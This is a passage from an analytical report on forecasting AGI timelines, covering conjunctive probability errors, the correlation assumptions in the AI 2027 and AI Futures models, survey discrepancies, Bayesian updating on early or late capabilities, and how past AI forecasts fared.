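Later researchers treated the overestimation as an established pattern. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) varied whether the events were repeated or unique and whether one caused another, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations. *Exploring the overestimation of conjunctive probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) still described the error as common. Some people even rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone, which cannot be true. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) reports that people make this error in 80% or more of judgments about some events but very rarely about others.

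These experiments support the case for multiplying. A person who estimates the probability of AGI directly may underestimate how much ten requirements reduce it. But the experiments don't show that people can estimate the ten probabilities accurately.

Costello and Watts explain such errors as the result of random noise in otherwise sound reasoning, and a simple version of this idea can account for both mistakes. Suppose a person estimates a probability by recalling past cases, and misremembers the outcome of each one with probability d. On average, the estimate will be

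estimate = (1 − 2d) × true probability + d

This pulls every estimate towards 50%. If d is 10%, a 95% chance seems like 86%, and a 5% chance seems like 14%. The next table applies this to ten independent steps.

| True chance of each step | True chance of all ten | Estimate for all ten as a whole | Product of ten separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | 15% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 58% | 22% |
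| 99% | 90% | 82% | 32% |

A forecaster who judges ten fairly uncertain steps as a whole gets too high an answer, but the same forecaster gets far too low an answer by multiplying the probabilities of ten nearly certain steps. Multiplying corrects overconfidence better when the steps are uncertain. In the AGI forecast, the steps about pandemics, depressions and delays caused by AI are the closest to nearly certain, with probabilities of at least 90% each.

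### What had happened by 2026

Three years is too short to settle a forecast for 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also didn't say how far each step should have progressed by 2026, so we can't check their forecast step by step. But some of the evidence is relevant to the reasons they gave for it.

On step 2, AI has learned some new tasks much faster than they might have expected. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in about as few moves as good human players, when its software preserved its reasoning between turns. But a failed move in a computer game wastes almost nothing. Their example of a harder case is cooking, because an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human can.

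That run is also relevant to step 3, because it cost about $19,000 for the whole benchmark. They estimated that an hour of a brain's computation would have cost at least $250,000 in 2023. Even allowing for better chips since then, AI can evidently do some kinds of human thinking with far less computation than they attribute to a brain. This makes the cheaper levels in step 3 more plausible, though games are a poor guide to what nearly all jobs would require.

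Their caution has more support in robotics, where the Stanford figure of 12% success on real household tasks suggests that step 4 was still far from complete in 2026.

Also, no war has stopped AI progress so far, but this changes the estimate only slightly. If the 30% risk in step 8 is spread evenly over 20 years, three years without such a war raise the chance of avoiding one from 70% to about 74%. Forecasters on Metaculus had given only a 5% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2025, so the fact that none happened is weak evidence about later years.

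If transformative AGI arrives by 2043, that will be much stronger evidence for high forecasts than its failure to arrive would be for low ones. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 0.4% chance and another gives it 25%. The second will have assigned about 62 times as much probability to the outcome if it arrives, while the first will have assigned only 1.3 times as much if it doesn't. Neither outcome would show whether multiplying steps is a good method in general, since a sound method can fail because of one bad input, such as the estimate of the brain's computation. Testing the method would take many forecasts, made both with and without separate steps.

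### When separate steps help

Breaking a target into steps works best when every step is necessary and the forecaster has separate evidence for each. Factory construction times and robot lifespans are easier to research than "AGI by 2043". The steps also help people find where they disagree. Someone who thinks 0.4% is absurd can dispute the estimate of the brain's computation or the need for robots, and work out how much changing it would affect the result.

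Multiplying the steps' probabilities is misleading when success in one area can make up for failure in another. Suppose an AI's cost depends on the sum of five independent, normally distributed improvements. Each improvement has a 50% chance of exceeding its average, and so does the total. The chance that all five exceed their averages is only 3%, but the total can exceed its average without that. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders handle this correctly within step 3, where efficient algorithms can compensate for expensive chips.

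A forecaster can test whether the probabilities really are conditional by estimating them in a different order. For any two steps,

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

Suppose a forecaster thinks the algorithms have a 60% chance of being invented, and that if they are, there is a 46% chance that enough chips will be built. The chance of both is 28%. Starting with the chips instead, the same forecaster might give them a 40% chance, and the algorithms a 90% chance if that many chips are built. The chance of both is now 36%. The two answers should match, and the higher one suggests that the 46% estimate didn't allow enough for how much inventing the algorithms would encourage companies to build chips.

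## How do published timeline forecasts treat several required capabilities?

Published forecasts rarely include an estimate of how strongly the arrival dates of different capabilities depend on each other. One exception is the model behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which uses a correlation of 0.7 that its forecasters chose by judgment. Other forecasters extend one trend and assume that everything else will follow, or go through a list of abilities and give a single overall probability. Survey respondents give a date and have to account for correlation mentally.

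### The gaps behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The forecast behind it, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a leading AI company will build a "superhuman coder". The company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. A superhuman coder must be able to build experiments, but it doesn't have to be able to decide which ones are worth running.

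In their preferred method, benchmarks-and-gaps, Lifland and Jurkovic first forecast when AI would match the best human's eight-hour score on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks. They then listed the gaps in what such a system could do. Each gap ends at a milestone that includes the previous one and adds a harder condition, so AI has to pass them in order. The table gives the median size of each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 rate. The last column combines the views of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

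| Gap | What AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete coding projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
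| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many agents as engineers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the list misses | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch gave the shortest estimate for the time horizon, which METR had measured, and the longest for every other gap. Without the time horizon, the medians add up to about 25 months for Lifland, 17 for Jurkovic and 62 for FutureSearch. Most of the disagreement was therefore about capabilities with little or no trend data.

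Lifland's estimate for feedback loops shows how he reached such numbers. He guessed that AI would need 1 to 18 months of progress to manage without repeated scored attempts at a task. He thought this would get AI only 5% to 50% of the way to handling work that is very hard to check, so he multiplied by 2 to 10. He then multiplied by 10% to 50%, because an AI that had passed the earlier milestones would already have covered most of the distance. He asked an AI model, o3-mini, to combine the three ranges, and it gave 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him.

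The last multiplication makes the gap conditional on earlier success. Lifland and Jurkovic also made the gap for parallel projects very short because the skills needed overlap with those for large codebases and long tasks. Overlapping skills therefore bring the milestones closer together in this model, apart from any correlation between the gap sizes.

### What the correlation of 0.7 does

The simulation adds up the gaps, drawing their sizes from a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.7. Lifland and Jurkovic justify the correlation by saying that the difficulties of achieving the capabilities "are likely correlated", but they don't report any measurement behind the 0.7.

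The choice of correlation has a large effect on the median because Lifland gave the six gaps other than the time horizon skewed, lognormal distributions. If those gaps are perfectly correlated, the median total is the sum of their medians, 24.5 months of progress. It rises to about 30 months at a correlation of 0.7 and to roughly 44 if the gaps are independent.

A single correlation also leaves out some of the forecasters' reasoning. FutureSearch thought that if AI passed the early milestones without becoming good at planning, poor planning could become the main obstacle to working without feedback. In that case, slow progress could follow quick progress through the early gaps, which would be a negative correlation.

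### Revisions and criticism

The original model gave a median date of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. In May 2025 Lifland moved his median to March 2030, mainly because he changed how the model handled diminishing returns to research. None of the changes he listed involved the correlation between gaps.

In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a coding error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. The error had made Lifland's median forecast about nine months too early. Lifland also found a mistake in his reasoning about the cost and speed gap. Without that mistake, he would have estimated the gap at about 9 or 23 months, depending on the data he used, instead of 6.9. By then, he and his colleagues had replaced the whole model.

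*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, is the most detailed published criticism of the AI 2027 timeline forecast. The AI 2027 write-up fits a curve to past RE-Bench scores to predict when AI will reach the required level, but titotal found that the code never uses the result. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand. Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" those ranges, but Jurkovic's most likely date was in the second half of 2025, before the curve's 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027.

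titotal also found the gaps inconsistent with the rest of the model. Lifland's estimate for engineering complexity assumes that time horizons double every three months when AI reaches that gap. But in the version where doublings keep getting faster, the doubling time would already have fallen to about 1.2 months.

A more basic objection is that the gap estimates are guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can validate them. The correlation between gaps is even harder to validate. Once AI has passed every milestone, forecasters will know how long each gap took, but they will have only one set of seven gaps. They would need to see several different histories of AI to tell whether the gaps tend to be long or short together.

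The list may also be incomplete. One critic in *comments on ai 2027*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that people are bad at judging what a task requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has crossed the original ones. A respondent points out that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the final goal, but accepts chess as a warning because people once thought it would require general intelligence. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for unlisted gaps, with an 80% range of 1 to 30 months. If the critic is right, this could be the most important row in the table.

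### Extending a single trend

Lifland and Jurkovic also used a simpler method that follows only the time horizon. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate in early 2025, assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months, and chose a threshold for the superhuman coder, which Jurkovic set at about a month and a half of human work.

Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month tasks in real work could probably automate large coding projects. But he set the threshold at ten years on METR's kind of task, partly because METR's tasks leave out difficulties such as poor feedback, and partly because the people METR timed were not the best experts and did not know the codebases. Ten years is 20 times as long as six months, or about 4.3 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, the higher threshold adds about 19 months to his forecast.

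It is worth much less if progress accelerates. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a 40% to 45% chance that every doubling would take 10% less time than the last. The time for n doublings is then

months = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n)

This curve reaches six months of work, about 12 doublings from 15 minutes, after 32 months. It reaches ten years of work, about 16.3 doublings, after 37 months, so the same allowance now delays the forecast by only about five months. As titotal points out, the curve goes to infinity at a fixed date whatever the threshold, here after 45 months. Anyone who uses it therefore assumes that capabilities with very different thresholds will arrive close together.

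A forecast based on one index, such as the time horizon or the ECI, ties every capability to that index, even if the forecaster is unsure what level each one requires. Lifland's 80% range for the required level runs from one month to 1,200 years. Even a range that wide can't account for a capability that improves at a different rate from the index, as driving did in METR's comparison.

### Coding, research judgment and everything else

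AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the *AI 2027* model in December 2025. It separates coding from research taste, which is the judgment used to set research directions, choose experiments and learn from the results. The first main milestone is an "automated coder" that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The next is a "superhuman AI researcher" that also matches the best human researcher's judgment and makes all the human researchers unnecessary.

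The time horizon still largely determines when coding is automated. Research judgment has its own starting level and rate of improvement, so an AI can be excellent at coding and still choose poor experiments. But the two capabilities are linked, because both improve with effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency. Automated coding also speeds up experiments, which leads to better models and so to better judgment. The project also deliberately correlated the parameters that set how fast each capability improves.

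The project's announcement does not give the size of that correlation, but one result shows the combined effect of these links. It measures how fast AI would accelerate its own research after full automation if its judgment were the only thing that kept improving. In 17% of all simulations, each doubling of research speed would take less than about 70% as long as the one before. The share rises to 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Part of this increase comes from parameters that affect progress both before and after the coder arrives, so it doesn't reveal the correlation that the project entered.

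Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, isn't sure this dependence is right. If automated coding takes a long time to arrive, companies will have far more computing power by then, so progress afterwards might be extremely fast. A later first milestone would then mean a shorter wait for the next ones. Since there are arguments in both directions, the correlation between the two waits could be positive or negative.

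The project models other skills much less carefully. One later milestone is AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the project defines as the ability to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. The project calculates this milestone's date from AI's research skills and calls the conversion "very rough". So the model has no separate trends for law, medicine or management. It also leaves out the automation of hardware research and production.

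Kokotajlo argues that some missing skills might not need separate forecasts. He considers it plausible that AI is still far from human level at learning continually and at learning from few examples. But he thinks much larger versions of current systems might automate AI research without either skill, and that the faster research would soon supply both. If lacking these skills would in fact delay the automation of research, the model's dates are too early.

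Lifland added a margin for such doubts. The model's median for the automated coder was late 2030, and he moved his own estimate to mid-2032, mostly to account for unknown errors and limits in the model and the possibility that useful training data would run short.

By April 2026, progress in coding had led Kokotajlo and Lifland to move their forecasts earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reports that his median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo had also reduced the required time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

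Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. Yet nearly all the evidence Kokotajlo lists concerns coding, such as new time horizons and the rapid growth in revenue from coding agents. The forecasters treat evidence of faster progress in coding as almost equally strong evidence of faster progress in everything else. This is reasonable only if progress in coding speeds up progress in other capabilities or has the same causes.

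The forecast is also fragile because it depends on one trend. When Kokotajlo kept his other December assumptions but had the time horizon grow at a constant rate instead of an accelerating one, his forecast for the automated coder moved back five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this sensitivity and offers a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The simpler model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. The note also argues that growth in computing power and partial automation could still produce extremely powerful AI even if coding is never fully automated and AI never develops superhuman research judgment. If so, the fastest forecasts require those two capabilities, but powerful AI in general does not.

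### Ten abilities and one forecast

Khoja and Hiscott started from the ten-ability definition of AGI rather than from a trend. They judged how hard the remaining gaps would be to close, and Khoja then gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with a total score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

The total is an average, but a 95% threshold makes it behave much more like a minimum. Each ability is worth 10 of the 100 points, and a model can lose fewer than 5 points overall, so it must earn more than half the points for every ability. That includes long-term memory storage, for which GPT-5 scored zero.

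Khoja and Hiscott don't give separate probabilities for the remaining barriers, so they neither assume independence nor state a correlation. They list five barriers in their conclusion: continual learning, visual reasoning, understanding how the physical world behaves, avoiding false statements, and memory for navigating a space. As an illustration, if all five were equally likely to be overcome by the end of 2028, a joint probability of 50% would require an 87% chance for each if they were independent, but only 74% in the Gaussian model with a correlation of 0.7. The published forecast is consistent with either set of assumptions.

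Their discussion does suggest that several barriers share a cause. On shape puzzles called Raven's matrices, leading models score 15 to 40 points higher when given a written description instead of the image. An engineer also found that enlarging the puzzles in an ARC test greatly lowered models' scores, although the logic stayed the same. The lost reasoning points may therefore come from poor vision, and better vision could raise both scores at once. Models also have good working memory for text but not for images or space, and better vision might improve that too.

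Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to improve AI's understanding of physics because they see general progress as "a tide that lifts many boats". They expect this even though the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether events in a video were physically possible. How often a model gives false answers seems to depend more on its developer. On a test of obscure facts, GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of questions, while Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often.

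A shared cause is least plausible for continual learning, because Khoja thinks it needs its own breakthrough. If the other four barriers were certain to be overcome by the end of 2028, Khoja's 50% would be a forecast for continual learning alone, and correlation would make no difference. If the others are also uncertain, correlation could make a large difference. Separate probabilities for the five barriers, and for some of them given the others, would show which case Khoja believes.

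### Why a survey can give dates decades apart

Surveys reveal even less of the reasoning behind their forecasts. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, asks one version of its AGI question about tasks and another about occupations. In the 2023 results, as cited by AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming people at every possible task, but 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. In the 2022 survey, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

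The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption doesn't explain the 69-year gap, because an occupation can be automatable long before anyone automates it. Some respondents may have thought a job involves more than its tasks, for example if patients insist on a human doctor.

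Another possible explanation is that respondents assume different levels of correlation for the two questions. They may picture one very capable machine when asked about "every task", but a long list of jobs that AI must master one by one when asked about occupations. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations, each with an expected date of 2047 and a standard deviation of 20 years. The expected date for the last occupation is also 2047 if the dates are perfectly correlated, about 2082 if their correlation is 0.7, and about 2112 if they are independent, which is close to the survey's answer.

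That match doesn't show that respondents reasoned this way, since the standard deviation and the number of occupations are invented. The answers also changed a lot when the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year instead of the year for a given probability. The gap is better evidence that wording affects answers than that respondents hold any particular view about correlation.

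### When one system must pass every test

Metaculus lists specific tests instead of using vague terms such as "every task". Its weaker AGI question uses the four tests described at the start of this report, which range from a convincing conversation to an Atari game. The stronger question also has four. The system must pass a two-hour conversation test that includes images and sound, assemble a complicated model car, score on MMLU at least 90% on average and 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first attempt.

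Both questions require a single unified system to pass all the tests, so a developer can't bundle a chatbot with a separate robot controller. In the stronger question, for example, the system should be able to talk about its progress while it builds the car.

The tests differ greatly in difficulty, which limits how much correlation can matter. Robots' poor results on household tasks suggest that the model car test is by far the hardest. If so, the forecast for the stronger question depends mostly on when robots can pass that test. This could explain much of the four-year gap between the two questions' medians, since the weaker question doesn't require a robot.

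We can't tell from the pooled forecast whether Metaculus users think this. One forecaster might expect everything except the robot by 2028, while another might consider all four tests uncertain but closely linked. Both could give a median of 2032, but a sudden advance in programming would change only the second person's forecast. To distinguish these views, Metaculus would have to ask about each test separately, and about some tests assuming others had been passed.

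*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and people with strong forecasting records, requires AGI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and their median date if it does was 2050. Together, these figures imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

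Requiring AI to do every occupation can add years to an AGI forecast, because one difficult occupation is enough to delay AGI. Suppose AI is expected to master each of 100 occupations on the same date, with a standard deviation of ten years. If the dates are independent, AI masters the last occupation about nine years after the 95th, on average. If each pair of dates has a correlation of 0.7, the gap is about five years. The AI Futures Project avoids this delay by setting its threshold at 95% of remote jobs.

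A difference of that size is probably too small to explain the gap between the two forecasts. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave only a 6% chance that AGI, loosely defined, would still not exist in 2050, while the institute's figures imply a chance of about 60% on its stricter definition. The two sides must also disagree about how fast the underlying capabilities will improve.

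## How should a forecast change when one capability arrives early or late?

If a forecaster thinks the arrival dates of two capabilities are correlated, the early arrival of one should make the forecast for the other earlier, and a late arrival should make it later. The size of the change depends on the correlation, how uncertain each date was, and how surprising the news is. The forecaster also has to account for the other capability still being missing, which can cancel most of the change.

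### The updating rule

Suppose the dates of capabilities A and B each have a normal distribution and a Gaussian copula with correlation ρ links them. Once A arrives,

change in expected date of B = ρ × (SD of B / SD of A) × (actual date of A − expected date of A)

new SD of B = old SD of B × √(1 − ρ²)

Suppose a forecaster expects capability A in 2032 and capability B in 2040, each with a standard deviation (SD) of five years. If A arrives in 2028, it is four years early.

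| Correlation ρ | B moves earlier by | New SD of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 years | 5.0 years |
| 0.3 | 1.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 0.7 | 2.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.9 | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |

If B's date is more uncertain than A's, B's forecast can move further than A's. With an SD of ten years for B and a correlation of 0.7, the same news brings B forward by 5.6 years. A difference in uncertainty could justify the revision that Kokotajlo reported in April 2026, when evidence about coding moved the forecasts for coding and for nearly all other cognitive work by about a year and a half each. Equal changes would require a perfect correlation if both dates were equally uncertain, but a correlation of 0.7 is enough if the date for other cognitive work is about 1.4 times as uncertain as the date for coding.

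Each additional early arrival changes the forecast less, because the first already provides most of the available information about the shared factor. If every pair of capabilities has a correlation of 0.7, one that arrives four years early makes the forecast for another capability 2.8 years earlier, while four that all arrive four years early make the forecast for a fifth 3.6 years earlier.

Some surprises are mostly noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, apparently almost five years early. But the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a reader pointed out that earlier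 models had already solved three between them. If the noise in A's measured date is as large as the forecaster's real uncertainty, the rule moves the forecast for B only half as far.

The rule also assumes that developers work on A and B in parallel. If they can't start on B until A arrives, A's early arrival brings B forward by the full four years, even if the two gaps are independent.

### Expected news and missing news

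News that everyone expected should change a forecast very little. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. The median estimates rose to 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters under the assumption that AI systems beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Both groups agreed that they would learn little from AI beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many already expected that by 2027.

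Suppose a forecaster gives capability A a 95% chance of arriving by some date and capability B a 40% chance. Even if B can't arrive without A, learning that A has arrived raises the chance of B only to about 42% (40% divided by 95%). Learning that A had not arrived by then would lower it to zero. A forecast should therefore change more when a widely expected capability fails to arrive than when it arrives.

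A forecast should also move back further when a related capability is still missing than when it has just arrived late. In the first example, if A arrives in 2036, four years late, the forecast for B moves back by about three years. If A is still missing in 2036, the forecaster should expect it close to 2039, and the forecast for B moves back by almost five years.

### The capabilities still missing are not a random sample

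Now suppose the forecaster expected both A and B in 2032, again with an SD of five years and a correlation of 0.7. If A arrives in 2028, the rule moves B's expected date to early 2029. But that forecast includes a 37% chance that B arrived before A, and the forecaster knows it didn't. Ruling those cases out moves the expected date to 2031.3, only about eight months earlier than the original forecast.

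A's early arrival still matters. If the forecaster had known only that B was missing in 2028, the expected date would have moved later, to 2033.8. The effects of A's early arrival and B's absence on the expected date nearly cancel.

There is a second reason for caution, which is that forecasters don't know which capabilities depend on the shared factor. Imagine that half of them do and half don't. Progress on the shared factor is fast, so that by 2030 each capability in the first half has had a 90% chance of arriving, compared with 30% in the second half. If a particular capability is still missing in 2030, the chance that it belongs to the first half is

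(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5%

Early success with language, mathematics and coding may be weak evidence about the capabilities AI still lacks, because those are likely to be the ones least similar to the capabilities it already has.

The gap between two capabilities' arrival dates is evidence about how correlated they are. Suppose a forecaster expects both capabilities on the same date, with a standard deviation of five years for each, and thinks their correlation is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2. The dates will be at least four years apart 7% of the time if the correlation is 0.9, and 53% of the time if it is 0.2. If one capability arrives and the other still hasn't four years later, the probability that the lower correlation is right rises from 50% to 88%.

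However, B can also arrive later than A because its threshold is high. If B's scores are rising as fast as A's but have further to go, the correlation may still be high, and faster progress on A is still a reason to expect B sooner. If B's scores haven't moved while A's have risen a lot, the forecaster has more reason to lower their estimate of the correlation. Computer use in 2025 looked like the first case, and long-term memory looked like the second.

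### What came early and what came late

If arrival dates are correlated, forecasts for different capabilities should tend to be wrong in the same direction. AI Digest's AI 2025 survey, which ran from the end of 2024, allows a small test of this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
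|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Four of the five results were above the median forecast, but two of those were almost exactly on it. Even if every error were an independent coin toss, at least four of the five would fall on the same side 37.5% of the time. Computer use was one of the capabilities furthest behind, which makes its result interesting, but OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

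By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario. The next table adds two earlier sets of forecasts.

| Forecasts | Faster than forecast | About right | Slower than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2025 survey | Cybench, OSWorld, AI companies' revenue | RE-Bench, FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified, public concern about AI |
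| *AI 2027* scenario, for 2025 | OpenAI's revenue (slightly) | Coding time horizon, most measures of computing power | SWE-bench Verified, AI's boost to software research, OpenAI's valuation |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022 | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, Mathematical Olympiad | None | None |
| Metaculus tournament, questions resolved by June 2023 | Benchmarks as a group | Economic indicators | Computing power, number of research papers |

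Whether the forecast for the coding time horizon was "about right" depends on which version we use. The horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical *AI 2027* trajectory, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the forecasters published, which contained an error.

The 2022 tournament gives the strongest evidence of errors in one direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers three language-model benchmarks and the date when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. Given those probabilities, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 if they were independent, and 2.3%, the smallest of the four, if they were as dependent as possible. Correlation therefore makes the results much less surprising, but the individual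 probabilities were probably too low as well. Experts gave the outcomes a higher average probability, 24.6%, but they also underestimated AI on all four.

These four questions have a lot in common, since three involve language models answering written questions and two involve mathematics. Outside benchmarks, errors often go the other way. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias, because forecasters' underestimates of benchmark scores offset their overestimates of computing power and the number of papers. Some of those questions had little to do with AI progress, such as one based on supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

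### Errors that forecasters share and errors that questions share

A simple model helps with interpreting these results. For one forecaster and one question,

error = shared part + question part + forecaster part + leftover

The shared part affects every AI question in the same period. The question part affects everyone who answers that question. The forecaster part is one person's general optimism or pessimism about AI. Averaging many people's forecasts removes the forecaster part and the leftover but keeps the shared and question parts. Only the shared part shows whether capabilities come early or late together.

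The revenue question in the AI 2025 survey shows how large a forecast error specific to one question can be. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the result, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Hundreds of people made a similar mistake about revenue, but this counts as only one surprise and doesn't tell us whether other forecasts will be too low.

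SWE-bench Verified scores fell short of the forecasts in both the survey and *AI 2027*, while revenue exceeded both. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. If a strong shared factor had driven all these measures in 2025, they should have missed the forecasts in the same direction.

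Forecasters can make correlated errors even if the capabilities are unrelated. In the survey, people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 tended to give higher forecasts for benchmarks, so their errors on different benchmarks would tend to be in the same direction. However, they were about as accurate as the other respondents. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain the errors in the 2022 tournament, because participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

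Recent forecast revisions are also less independent than they look. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) cut the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from around 25% to about 15%. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates later during 2025. In early 2026, by contrast, Redwood Research reported that two successive generations of coding models had beaten expectations, and Planned Obsolescence (2026) described month-old forecasts for software engineering as much too conservative. These forecasters were all reacting to progress in coding, so their agreement is weak evidence about law, robotics or memory.

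Even the shared part can have two causes. Progress may really have sped up in every field, or forecasters may have relied on the same wrong assumption. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of an earlier timeline model by Cotra. The model was close on spending and the price of computing, but it assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year, while the review puts the figure at 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become about four times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. Such an error would make the forecast too late for every capability that depends on algorithms.

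### Shocks that move every date

Shortages of chips, electricity or money can delay all capabilities together. Suppose each capability's arrival date is the sum of a shared delay with a standard deviation of four years and an independent part with a standard deviation of three years. The total standard deviation is √(4² + 3²), or five years, and the correlation between any two arrival dates is 16 / 25, or 0.64.

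A shared limit often matters more for late dates than for early ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance that companies can't get enough electricity for training, which would delay capabilities A and B by ten years each. Without a shortage, the forecaster expects A in 2032 and B in 2042, with independent dates and a standard deviation of three years for each. Including the possible shortage, the expected date for B is 2044.

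If A arrives in 2029, the shortage is almost ruled out, so the forecast for B moves two years earlier. An even earlier arrival couldn't move it any further. But if A still hasn't arrived in 2037, the chance of a shortage rises above 80%, and the forecast for B moves about six years later. The updating rule for normally distributed dates would miss this difference because it treats early and late surprises alike.

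Forecasters already expect some limits that capabilities share. The AI Futures Project stretched the rest of the *AI 2027* timeline to fit the 65% pace. The period from automated coding to superintelligence, originally set in 2027, moved to between late 2027 and mid-2029. When the project also allowed for slower growth in training compute and research staff, the period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Stretching a timeline to a 65% pace delays distant events most, adding about six months to an event forecast one year away and 2.7 years to one forecast five years away. This method also assumes that every capability has slowed equally, although the project's own grades varied widely between measures.

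Funding could also run short. In the survey that included LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert expected the capacity of the world's very large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Some panelists thought a bubble was driving the high company valuations and rapid construction. If investors withdrew, new chips and power plants would arrive late for every kind of AI research.

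Companies might also pause training because of safety concerns. The delay to the first arrival would depend on how many companies stopped. The AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that the leading US company was zero to two months ahead of its rivals. If a rival was two months behind, a six-month pause by the leader alone would delay the first arrival by about two months, while a six-month pause by every company would delay it by six months.

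If a company holds back a finished model, outsiders find out later that the first system has passed a threshold, though the date it did so is unchanged. Scores on several public benchmarks could then seem to stall together while the company already has a model that would beat them. A forecaster should estimate the dates of such a release delay directly instead of counting each missing benchmark score as separate evidence of slow progress.

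### A procedure for forecasters

1. **State how the target depends on its capabilities.** They may be parallel requirements, steps in a sequence or alternative routes, and correlation affects each of these differently.

2. **Estimate each capability alone.** Choose a threshold, then give a median date and a range. This shows how much of the forecast depends on one very late capability.

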